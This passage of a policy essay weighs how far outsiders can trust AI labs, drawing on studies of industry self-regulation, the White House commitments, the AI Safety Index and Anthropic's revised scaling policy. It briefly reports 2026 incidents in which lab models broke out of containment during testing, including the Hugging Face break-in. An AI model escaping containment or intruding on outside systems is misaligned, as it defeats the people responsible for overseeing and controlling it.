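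The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how OSHA applied these rules in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). It identified 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA placed 5 of them on conditional status for a year, 5 withdrew voluntarily, and OSHA let 17 continue until their next scheduled review. It had not yet reviewed the other 3 because investigations were still open. One site that stayed had three separate fatal accidents. Another kept its Star status even though, after a death, it received seven citations for serious violations and one for discrepancies in its injury records.

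The 32 deaths don't prove that the member sites were unusually dangerous. GAO's figures imply that these sites employed about 520,000 people in 2003 and 885,000 in 2008, so the death rate was just under one per 100,000 workers a year. That is well below the national rate, though the comparison is rough because the national figure includes farming, fishing and road accidents. GAO criticized OSHA's response to the deaths, and that criticism holds even if the sites were safer than average.

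OSHA officials told GAO that members' injury rates were about 50% below their industries' averages. This figure can't show that the programme works, because a site needs a below-average rate to join. It also depends on the accuracy of the sites' own reports. GAO sampled 184 sites and could compare reported rates with OSHA's on-site findings at 57% of them. The rates differed at 35% of the sites compared. One site had reported no injuries when its true rate was 1.7 per 100 workers. Some employees said that managers used the programme's requirements to press them not to report injuries.

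Even by the reported figures, 12% of sites had at least one three-year average rate above their industry's. One of them reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. OSHA had a reason not to expel sites, because it wanted the programme to grow. It was giving its regional offices yearly targets for new members, and the number of sites more than doubled in five years.

Four years later the problems were still there. *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), an audit by the Department of Labor's inspector general, found that 13% of participants had above-average injury rates or citations for safety violations. *OSHA doesn't have sufficient control over VPP program*, a summary of the audit in the trade magazine ISHN, adds that 60% of the injury rates the auditors examined differed by more than half from the underlying records. The auditors picked those cases by judgement, so the percentage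 doesn't apply to the whole programme. OSHA replied that most sites had exemplary safety systems.

The trade association for America's chemical distributors was much stricter. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that it expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to submit their environmental policies for review. In 1998 it began requiring on-site audits by an outside firm, and it expelled nine more companies that refused them. By April 2000 the auditors had made more than 120 visits and told three companies to correct their systems and pay for a second audit.

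The distributors were willing to do this because Responsible Care required their suppliers, the chemical manufacturers, to check the firms that handled their products. The distributors preferred one shared audit to a separate inspection by every manufacturer. A distributor that left the association would still have had to satisfy the manufacturers. Lenox points out that voluntary programmes are usually limited in what they can do because a firm that faces punishment can leave. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners.

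Nobody seems to have measured whether the distributors' programme prevented accidents or spills, and Nash calls for studies that would. The association kept the names of expelled companies secret and left audit reports with the audited firms. So an outsider could learn that a distributor was a member in good standing, but not how well it had done in its audits.

### Peer inspection and a regulator in the background

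People who want AI labs to police themselves can point to nuclear power as an example of successful self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes how INPO helped transform the industry. The title refers to the companies' motive, the belief that another serious accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

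INPO's inspection teams include people on loan from other power companies. When a team finds a weakness, it documents the causes and works with the plant to correct it, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. In a presentation, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists other sources of INPO's influence, including numerical grades, confidentiality, pressure from the rest of the industry and the effect on insurance rates.

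Chief executives also have to answer to each other. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes a nuclear official as saying, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

INPO is a voluntary body, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs it with legally binding rules. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC also relies on INPO to oversee some training programmes.

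INPO's own effect is hard to measure because every US company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it, leaving no non-members for comparison. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), an industry report, credits 20 years of improvement to the power companies' culture, the NRC, INPO and a change in the NRC's methods, without separating their effects. Camacho mentions 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and concluded that it had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

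Camacho also notes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding. This is weak evidence, because even if serious accidents happened once every 50 years on average, there would be about a 39% chance of going 47 years without one.

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) tested whether what INPO measures is related to safety. It used a 2010 survey of 2,876 staff at 63 nuclear sites, covering 97% of US plants. Staff rated 60 statements about matters such as whether managers put safety ahead of production and whether people felt able to admit mistakes. The researchers, one of whom worked for INPO, then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of performance in the same year and the next.

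Sites with better survey scores did better on 6 of the 11 measures in 2010 and on 7 in 2011. For unplanned emergency shutdowns of a reactor, the correlation with the survey score was −0.37 in the same year and −0.27 a year later. The scores therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation between sites in the following year's shutdowns. If scores and shutdowns followed bell curves, a site with an above-average score would have had a 59% chance of having fewer shutdowns the following year than the typical site, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

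That is useful information, but not much for a detailed survey with access to nearly every plant. Together, the survey's nine components predicted the next year's staff complaints to the NRC far better than they predicted shutdowns. This isn't surprising, since both the survey answers and the complaints came from staff.

It is harder to test whether a regulator in the background makes a programme work, because few regulators choose whom to inspect at random. But California chose workplaces for safety inspections by lottery, which removes the selection effect. ISHN's *Study* (2012) reports that the inspections made workplaces safer without destroying jobs. So compulsory inspection can work on its own, and some of the nuclear industry's improvement may be due to the NRC.

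Regulators can also weaken a voluntary programme by rewarding participants with less scrutiny. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied 33/50, a US government programme that asked firms to cut toxic pollution. They found evidence that regulators scrutinised participants less and that firms joined expecting this. VPP's exemption from routine inspections is a similar reward, and it may appeal more to firms with something to hide.

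### The programmes compared

| Programme | Checks | Penalties | Outcome measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Self-assessment, later optional peer review | No expulsions for poor performance | Toxic emissions | Members dirtier and no faster to improve (King and Lenox) |
| Sustainable Slopes | None | None | Environmental scorecard | Members more likely to score poorly (Rivera and De Leon) |
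| VPP | Government visits | Removal, rarely applied after deaths | Injury rates | 12% of sites above industry average, no sound comparison with non-members (GAO) |
| OHSAS 18001, United States | Outside certification | Loss of certificate | Injuries and illnesses | Safer beforehand, then a further 20% fall (Viswanathan and colleagues) |
| OHSAS 18001 and similar, Denmark | Outside certification | Loss of certificate | Severe accidents | 14% lower beforehand, no further fall (Dyreborg and colleagues) |
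| OHSAS 18001, Spain | Outside certification | Loss of certificate | Minor, serious and fatal accidents | No significant difference except more deaths (Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues) |
| ISO 14001, United States | Outside certification | Loss of certificate | Environmental performance | Better beforehand, then further improvement |
| Chemical distributors' code | Outside audit every three years | Expulsion, used at least 12 times | None | Unknown (Nash) |
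| INPO | Inspection by peers, with grades | Peer pressure, insurance costs, regulator | Plant performance | No non-members to compare; staff survey scores weakly predict shutdowns (Morrow and colleagues) |

The programmes with the toughest penalties and the closest inspection have the weakest data on outcomes. Good comparisons exist only for optional outside certification, and their results are mixed.

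### How far this carries over to AI labs

These studies cover hundreds or thousands of workplaces, and there will never be enough AI labs to repeat a comparison of 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 others. Outsiders can still use averages from other industries, as an insurer uses data on existing ships to price cover for a new kind, but they can't check whether labs behave like the firms in the studies. With so few labs, one unusual chief executive could also matter more than any general tendency.

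Firms also have different incentives when there are few of them. Gunningham argues that large chemical companies had a motive to improve because the public could easily trace a disaster to the company responsible, and the company could not hide the link with advertising. The leading AI labs are at least as visible. A small group can also monitor its members more easily than an industry of 1,500 firms can.

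But most of the nuclear companies sold electricity in their own territories, so they could help each other run their reactors without losing customers. AI labs compete for the same customers and researchers, and a lab that shares what it knows about making a model safe may also reveal how it made the model powerful.

AI companies may also have a weaker sense of shared fate. Nash observes that environmental codes tend to appear in industries such as bulk chemicals, where the public doesn't distinguish one producer from another, while drug companies, whose products people value, have felt less need for one. AI labs sell directly to the public under their own names, so a lab might hope to gain customers from a rival's accident. But Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that one lab's trouble can put pressure on others.

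Camacho reports that many reactor start-ups, often with founders from the technology industry, are reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers in April 2026. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit, and an industry consultant thought newcomers saw INPO as more red tape. Unlike INPO's founders, these companies haven't just lived through an accident. If they build reactors without joining, researchers will finally be able to compare members with non-members.

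A more serious difficulty is that no AI lab has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can check whether members of some future programme cause fewer of them. The nuclear industry has a partial solution. Morrow and colleagues explain that, because accidents are so rare, the industry relies on lesser events that happen more often, such as emergency shutdowns and inspection findings. AI labs have lesser events too, including the break-ins of 2026. But while engineers understand fairly well how a minor fault in a reactor can lead to a meltdown, researchers still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would begin, so they can't be sure which minor failures to count.

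Counting the wrong kinds of incident could be misleading. In the nuclear survey, the rate of ordinary workplace injuries was the only one of the 11 measures with no significant link to the overall score in either year. A plant can be good at preventing falls and burns without being good at running its reactor. Similarly, a lab might be excellent at stopping its chatbot from insulting customers but poor at containing a model under test. The Spanish figures, though flawed, suggest the same problem, since certified firms had fewer minor accidents but more deaths.

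The studies' injury figures therefore don't carry over to AI, but the way programmes sort firms may. A badge that requires nothing of firms attracts badly run ones as readily as well-run ones, while an audit that badly run firms would struggle to pass discourages them from joining. This should hold for almost any kind of harm, provided that the auditors examine the activities that could cause it and visit often. OSHA's inspectors return to a Star site every three to five years, and in that time an AI lab may replace its main model several times.

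### A starting estimate

Half of all firms are safer than the median firm in their industry, so an outsider who knows nothing about a particular firm can start with a 50% chance that it is safer than the median. Learning that the firm belongs to a self-regulation programme should then change that estimate.

For a programme with no checks, the Responsible Care data gave a likelihood ratio of about 0.66, which lowers an estimate of 50% to 40%. The ski industry's results point in the same direction but don't supply a ratio. Because AI labs differ from chemical firms in many ways, it is sensible to move the ratio partway back towards 1, to perhaps 0.8. The estimate is then about 44%, or closer to 50% if nearly every lab belongs to the programme, so membership isn't a reason to think better of a lab in either case.

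For a programme with outside checks, the Danish result is a reasonable guide, since it is the more cautious of the two matched comparisons. Certified workplaces had about 15% fewer severe accidents than similar ones. What this implies for a single workplace depends on how much accident rates vary within an industry, so it needs an assumption:

- If a workplace one standard deviation worse than typical has about 1.65 times the typical accident rate, then 63% of certified workplaces are safer than the typical one, and the ratio is about 1.7.
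- If it has about 2.7 times the typical rate, then 56% are safer, and the ratio is about 1.3.

The midpoint of 1.5 would raise a 50% estimate to 60%. For AI labs, the lower figure of 1.3 seems more prudent and would raise it to about 57%. An outsider should use this figure only if the check is voluntary, a careless lab would find it hard to pass, and failing it would hurt the lab.

These percentages compare a lab with its competitors, so they don't show that the typical lab is safe. An outsider who doubts that any lab is sufficiently committed to safety can apply the same ratios to a lower starting probability, such as 20%. That would rise to about 25% for a lab that passes a demanding voluntary check and fall to about 17% for one that signs up to a programme without checks.

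The adjustment also applies more to some parts of trustworthiness than to others. An audit of procedures mostly tests competence, and volunteering for a difficult one is some evidence of commitment, but neither reveals much about candour. VPP's members had passed inspections lasting several days, but at about a third of the sites GAO could check, the injury rates they reported didn't match what inspectors found.

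## What AI labs' frameworks and assurances have been worth

A starting estimate drawn from other industries is the same for every AI lab. A lab's promises may help distinguish it from the others, but only if breaking them would hurt the lab.

### The price of breaking a promise

| Kind of promise | Example | What the lab loses by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal assurance | An executive tells an investor that the lab will not release the most powerful model on the market | Very little, because the lab can dispute what the executive said |
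| Public pledge | The commitments that 16 companies made to the White House from 2023 | Some reputation, if anyone notices |
| Published framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | More reputation, because critics can compare its conduct with the text |
| Contract | The terms on which a lab supplies a customer | Damages, or the customer |
| Law | California's SB 53 | Fines, and the risk that staff report the breach |

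SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, makes the commitments in it legally binding. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so even the smallest large developer could pay the maximum fine for one violation out of a day's revenue. Losing a major contract would hurt far more, but only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

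The law's protection for whistleblowers may deter labs more than its fines do. Employees in California can report a breach of their company's published safety policy to the authorities, and the company is not allowed to retaliate. This makes outsiders more likely to learn of a breach.

Other jurisdictions have similar rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and enforcement was due to begin in August 2026. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the underlying law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires more detailed frameworks than California does.

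### Four kinds of costly signal

Governments also have to judge whether rivals mean what they say, and scholars of international relations have studied how they do it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, apply this work to AI. (CSET is a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.) They describe four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender pays:

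- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that costs nothing at first but would be embarrassing to break. A lab does this when it promises to test its models before release.
- **Sunk costs** are payments that the sender makes at the start and can't recover, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due over time, so the sender has to keep paying. Anthropic paid them when it held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similar one.
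- **Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back through later conduct. Making models more interpretable, so that researchers can understand how they work inside, is expensive, but a lab that uses the results to find faults gets a better product.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added installment and reducible costs to the two kinds of cost scholars already recognised, and tested all four in experiments. Each kind made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. Credible here means that observers believed the signal, though they weren't necessarily right to.

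CSET also cautions that companies may see costs differently from governments. A sum that would strain a small company may be trivial for a rich lab.

Anthropic sent a more expensive signal in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* says the company published a 244-page report on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release the model to the public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access so they could strengthen their defences first. It gave up sales that a purely commercial lab would have wanted, so this is good evidence of commitment.

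This is weaker evidence than it first appears, though, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. The restraint was also fairly short. Nine weeks later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which was significantly more capable than its previous releases. Fable 5 did have safeguards, and the delay gave defenders some time to prepare.

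### The White House commitments

In July 2023, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

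In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed 16 companies using what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the remaining cases with their co-authors.

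The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple had the lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper gives slightly different averages in different places, but these fit the scores it lists for individual companies.)

These scores measure disclosure, not safety. A company with excellent security would have scored zero if it had published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing too much about how a lab protects its weights could help thieves. But every question about weight security had a yes from at least one company, so the others could probably have published something without much risk.

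High scores are also hard to interpret. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which helped raise the average for that item to 92%.

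Scoring companies on their commitments can't make up for gaps in the commitments. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had promised to test their models but hadn't explained how the results would affect release decisions. A company could therefore find that a model was dangerous, release it anyway and still get full marks for testing. In the incidents disclosed in July 2026, labs failed to contain models during tests, and none of the 30 questions covers that ability.

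The scores also don't show that signing changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap is a selection effect, like the one among certified workplaces.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader in scope. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, using company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each heading, and the institute averaged the grades.

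No company scored above a C+. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. (The Index gives OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another, but 2.28 is just below its cutoff for a C+.) Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Index's evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins, so outsiders can use grades that the incidents did not influence. However, the institute had to assume that the companies' official reports were truthful. Companies also earn credit under a few headings for sharing the institute's outlook or helping its work, for example by endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, or by answering the institute's survey.

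The Index ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above Meta, as do Wang and colleagues. Both rankings rely heavily on the same kind of public documents, so an outsider shouldn't count their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence.

The Index's most important finding for anyone weighing a lab's promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger levels.

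### How the pause commitments changed

Anthropic's retreat is the easiest to trace. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy consisted of if-then commitments that required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind.

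Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* compares the old and new policies. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits to its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what competitors do. But security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, which the old policy had presented as Anthropic's own commitment, is now a recommendation for the industry.

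Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it is continuing to develop them. It also published a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger level, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. The company emphasized competition more in comments to the press. The Next Web reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that a company statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

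The evidence on the other three labs is thinner, because the Index relies on one reviewer's reading of their frameworks. The reviewer noted that OpenAI's April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. The reviewer also judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier versions, and that Meta had retreated too.

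Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that these offers apply only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and verifiably. Those conditions may never be met, so a lab risks little by making such an offer.

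### Honest learning or a broken promise?

Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision at Anthropic, presents the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as learning from design flaws. He says he always expected the policy to change substantially, but he accepts that people could easily have believed Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

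Both descriptions fit parts of the revision. A change looks most like honest learning when a lab responds to something it could not have known when it made the promise. Anthropic's difficulty judging danger levels fits this description, because the company had expected a reasonably clear line and found a wide grey area. In May 2025, it activated its safeguards against biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

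Competition was much easier to foresee. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Karnofsky on the original idea. In 2023 it was already discussing what to do if cautious labs slowed down and others rushed ahead. Karnofsky also writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

An outsider should also check whether the lab had reserved the right to change course. Anthropic had reserved it for limited cases. The first version of its policy allowed it to loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second also allowed this if a competitor was about to pass a danger level without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments had therefore always been conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and they say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pause commitment was binding.

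The timing counts against Anthropic more than the wording does. The company changed the policy before it had to pause, so it didn't break the old rule while that rule was in force. However, Karnofsky reports its leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next danger levels within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required protections by then without a pause or something close to it. Anthropic therefore withdrew the commitment when it was likely to become very hard to keep.

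Under the old policy, acknowledging that a model had crossed a danger level could trigger burdensome requirements or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive to conclude that none had. American worksites in OSHA's voluntary programme had a similar incentive to underreport injuries, since they needed low injury rates to stay in. The Risk Reports that replaced the commitment should reduce this problem, because Anthropic can now admit to a high risk without having to stop work. But this also means that an alarming report need not change what the company does. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

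They nevertheless came to view the revision more favourably, because they thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. That is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it implies that the old promise was worth less than many people thought. The new approach to danger levels looks like learning, but Anthropic seems to have dropped the pause commitment because it was too burdensome. The company announced the change openly and explained it at length, which is evidence of candour, though the change itself suggests weaker commitment.

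An example shows how much such a reversal should matter. Suppose 60 of 100 committed labs and 20 of 100 uncommitted labs pledge to pause. When the pledge becomes hard to keep, 30 of the 60 committed labs and 18 of the 20 uncommitted labs drop it.

| | Committed labs | Uncommitted labs | Chance that such a lab is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the pledge | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Later dropped it | 30 | 18 | 63% |
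| Kept it | 30 | 2 | 94% |

In this invented example, a pledge is most informative once keeping it requires a sacrifice. A lab that abandons a pledge can still deserve more trust than it did before pledging, if even committed labs would often have abandoned it. If the Index is right that all four leading labs retreated, that is mainly a reason to trust the whole group less, and it does little to distinguish one lab from another.

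The episode also suggests that a lab loses little by withdrawing a pledge. Anthropic received plenty of criticism, but less than seven months later it was preparing the huge fundraising that Olson reported. Other labs will have noticed, so outsiders should now give less weight to a pledge of this kind from any lab, unless something besides reputation holds the lab to it.

Anthropic did keep a different commitment at about the same time. The Next Web reports that the company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Days after the policy revision, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company. Anthropic also lost its contract. Few companies would accept such losses just to look principled, so this is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up business for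 some of their principles. It is weaker evidence about how carefully they control their own models, because the limits were on what a customer could do.

### Disputes over informal assurances

Published policies at least give people a text to consult when they disagree about what a lab committed to. Disputes over informal assurances are often about what somebody said in a meeting and whether the listener understood it as a promise or a plan.

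Before Anthropic had a framework, several people believed it had promised not to release models more powerful than those already on the market. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood this to be the company's policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern got the same impression from speaking to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in October 2022. The company's early releases were consistent with such a policy, and CSET treated the delay in releasing Claude as a costly signal. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier. Some Anthropic employees later told a critic that there had never been an explicit commitment, and that holding back might have been the company's working priority at the time.

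In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls asking Anthropic employees about the earlier assurance on powerful models. He says they disputed that Anthropic had broken any such promise and offered the Responsible Scaling Policy as an explicit commitment to which he should hold the company. More than a dozen times, he says, employees told him that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

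Karnofsky replied that his own writing on such commitments had generally included escape clauses and relied on governments to act. Another commenter who defended the revision said they were surprised that critics had given so few specific examples of who had promised what. Both sides could be telling the truth, since employees may sincerely have described the policy in stronger terms than its text or its designer did.

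In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over four years. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI's written promise didn't include a yearly schedule, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it was behind.

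Outsiders can rarely tell whether a speaker in such a dispute misled people, communicated badly or changed their mind. If several listeners independently came away with the same impression, one person's misunderstanding is a less likely explanation. But people who heard no promise have little reason to come forward, so the listeners who speak up aren't a fair sample.

A more practical question is what the lab did once it knew that people were relying on the assurance. A candid lab will correct a flattering misunderstanding even if it loses some goodwill by doing so. If a lab lets investors or recruits keep believing it has made a commitment when it doesn't think it has, that is evidence against its candour, even if nobody lied. Before an incident, an informal assurance should barely change an outsider's estimate of the lab's trustworthiness. Someone with bargaining power, such as an investor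 or a sought-after recruit, can ask the lab to put the assurance in writing, and will learn more from the lab's answer than from the assurance.

### What a published framework is worth

Publishing a safety framework was once voluntary, so it was some evidence that a lab was committed to safety. If 90% of committed labs and 80% of others would publish one voluntarily, the likelihood ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1. Publication would then raise the estimated probability that a lab is committed from 50% to only 53%. Not publishing would have been stronger evidence, with a ratio of 10/20, or 0.5, which would lower the estimate from 50% to 33%.

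SB 53 removes most of the information that publishing a framework gave about a lab's commitment to safety. Once the law requires every large developer to publish one, nearly all labs will do so, committed or not, and the likelihood ratio approaches 1. Four of the nine companies in the Index (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had no framework of their own, but none of them is American and three are Chinese. An outsider should compare them with companies under similar rules before reading much into the lack of a framework.

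Outsiders can still learn from what a lab puts in its framework and whether it complies. The frameworks in the Index differ a good deal in content.

| Lab | Framework | Harm it is meant to prevent | A weakness that reviewers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | The most extreme risks, such as threats to human existence | No longer commits to pause |
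| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Leaders can override the safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | "Severe harm", without a figure | Unclear who has authority to decide |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Catastrophic outcomes, described in words | Board has no power over releases |
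| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No defined decision-maker |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's financial threshold is more than a hundred times higher. Neither definition would cover a break-in that harmed only a few companies, so a lab could follow its framework perfectly and still have an incident like those of July 2026.

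Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so the threat of fines presumably applies to that and not to the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework uses thresholds like California's but mainly covers released models. It applies to only some internal uses, and Anthropic said it was still developing separate procedures for the rest. The break-ins resulted from work inside the labs, where the legally binding promises may be weakest.

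It is harder to see whether a lab follows its framework than to see what the framework says, but there is some evidence that frameworks have changed what labs do. Karnofsky believes that without something like the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and the filters sometimes blocked legitimate requests and annoyed customers. Karnofsky has an interest in thinking that his work mattered, but he is more critical of the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, such as limiting how quickly data could leave its systems, and he worries that the company neglected more ordinary precautions as a result. Staff also disagreed about whether the policy required protection against sophisticated insiders.

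If Anthropic's own staff could read the security standard in two ways, outsiders had little chance of checking whether the company had met it. A precise requirement is more useful, especially if an independent party confirms that the lab met it at significant cost. Suppose 60% of committed labs and 30% of others would delay a profitable release because a safeguard wasn't ready. Seeing a lab do this would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise the estimated probability that it is committed from 50% to 67%, much more than the three-point increase from publishing the framework.

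An incident gives outsiders a rare chance to check a lab's stated plans against what it has done. Anthropic's February roadmap included the goal of keeping complete central records of its critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats. Five months later, the company discovered past break-ins by going through its old records. That gave outsiders good reason to ask how much of the planned system it had built.

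## What the incident itself shows

Outsiders need to decide what an incident is evidence about before they read the lab's explanation of it. People used the Hugging Face break-in to judge both how dangerous AI is in general and how trustworthy OpenAI is, which are separate questions.

### Risk from AI and trust in a lab

The economist Tyler Cowen listed three possible updates in *The optimal Bayesian update?*, a July 2026 note on Marginal Revolution. The break-in had been sooner and more dramatic than expected, which was a reason to worry more. But Chinese software that Cowen considered inferior seemed to have done well as a defence, and the break-in had apparently harmed nobody, both reasons to worry less. He called the net effect indeterminate and thought few people were paying attention to the two reassuring points.

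The blogger Scott Alexander disputed both points in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Hugging Face used the Chinese model to analyse the break-in after it had succeeded, not to prevent it, and the model failed to identify the culprit. Alexander also thought a harmless first case was a poor guide to later ones, just as a cancer can be serious even if its first symptom is a mild cough. People already know from long experience how much damage hackers can do, and one harmless case adds little to that knowledge.

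Others read too much into the incident in the opposite direction, claiming it proved that current alignment techniques (methods of training models to behave as intended) don't work. Alexander quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who objected to this claim. Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had not applied such training to some of the models involved, though the company had not said so.

Cowen's points don't settle how far to trust OpenAI. They concern what AI systems can do, how well their targets can defend themselves and how much damage follows, and all three could have been the same if the models had belonged to the most careful lab in the industry. Judging a lab requires evidence that would probably have looked different at a better or worse one. If every lab's models were equally likely to break out, an incident should raise an outsider's estimate of the danger from AI without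 changing how they rank the labs. Conversely, an outsider who learned that a lab had falsified a minor safety test should trust that lab less, but would have learned almost nothing about how dangerous AI is.

### Why a count of incidents misleads

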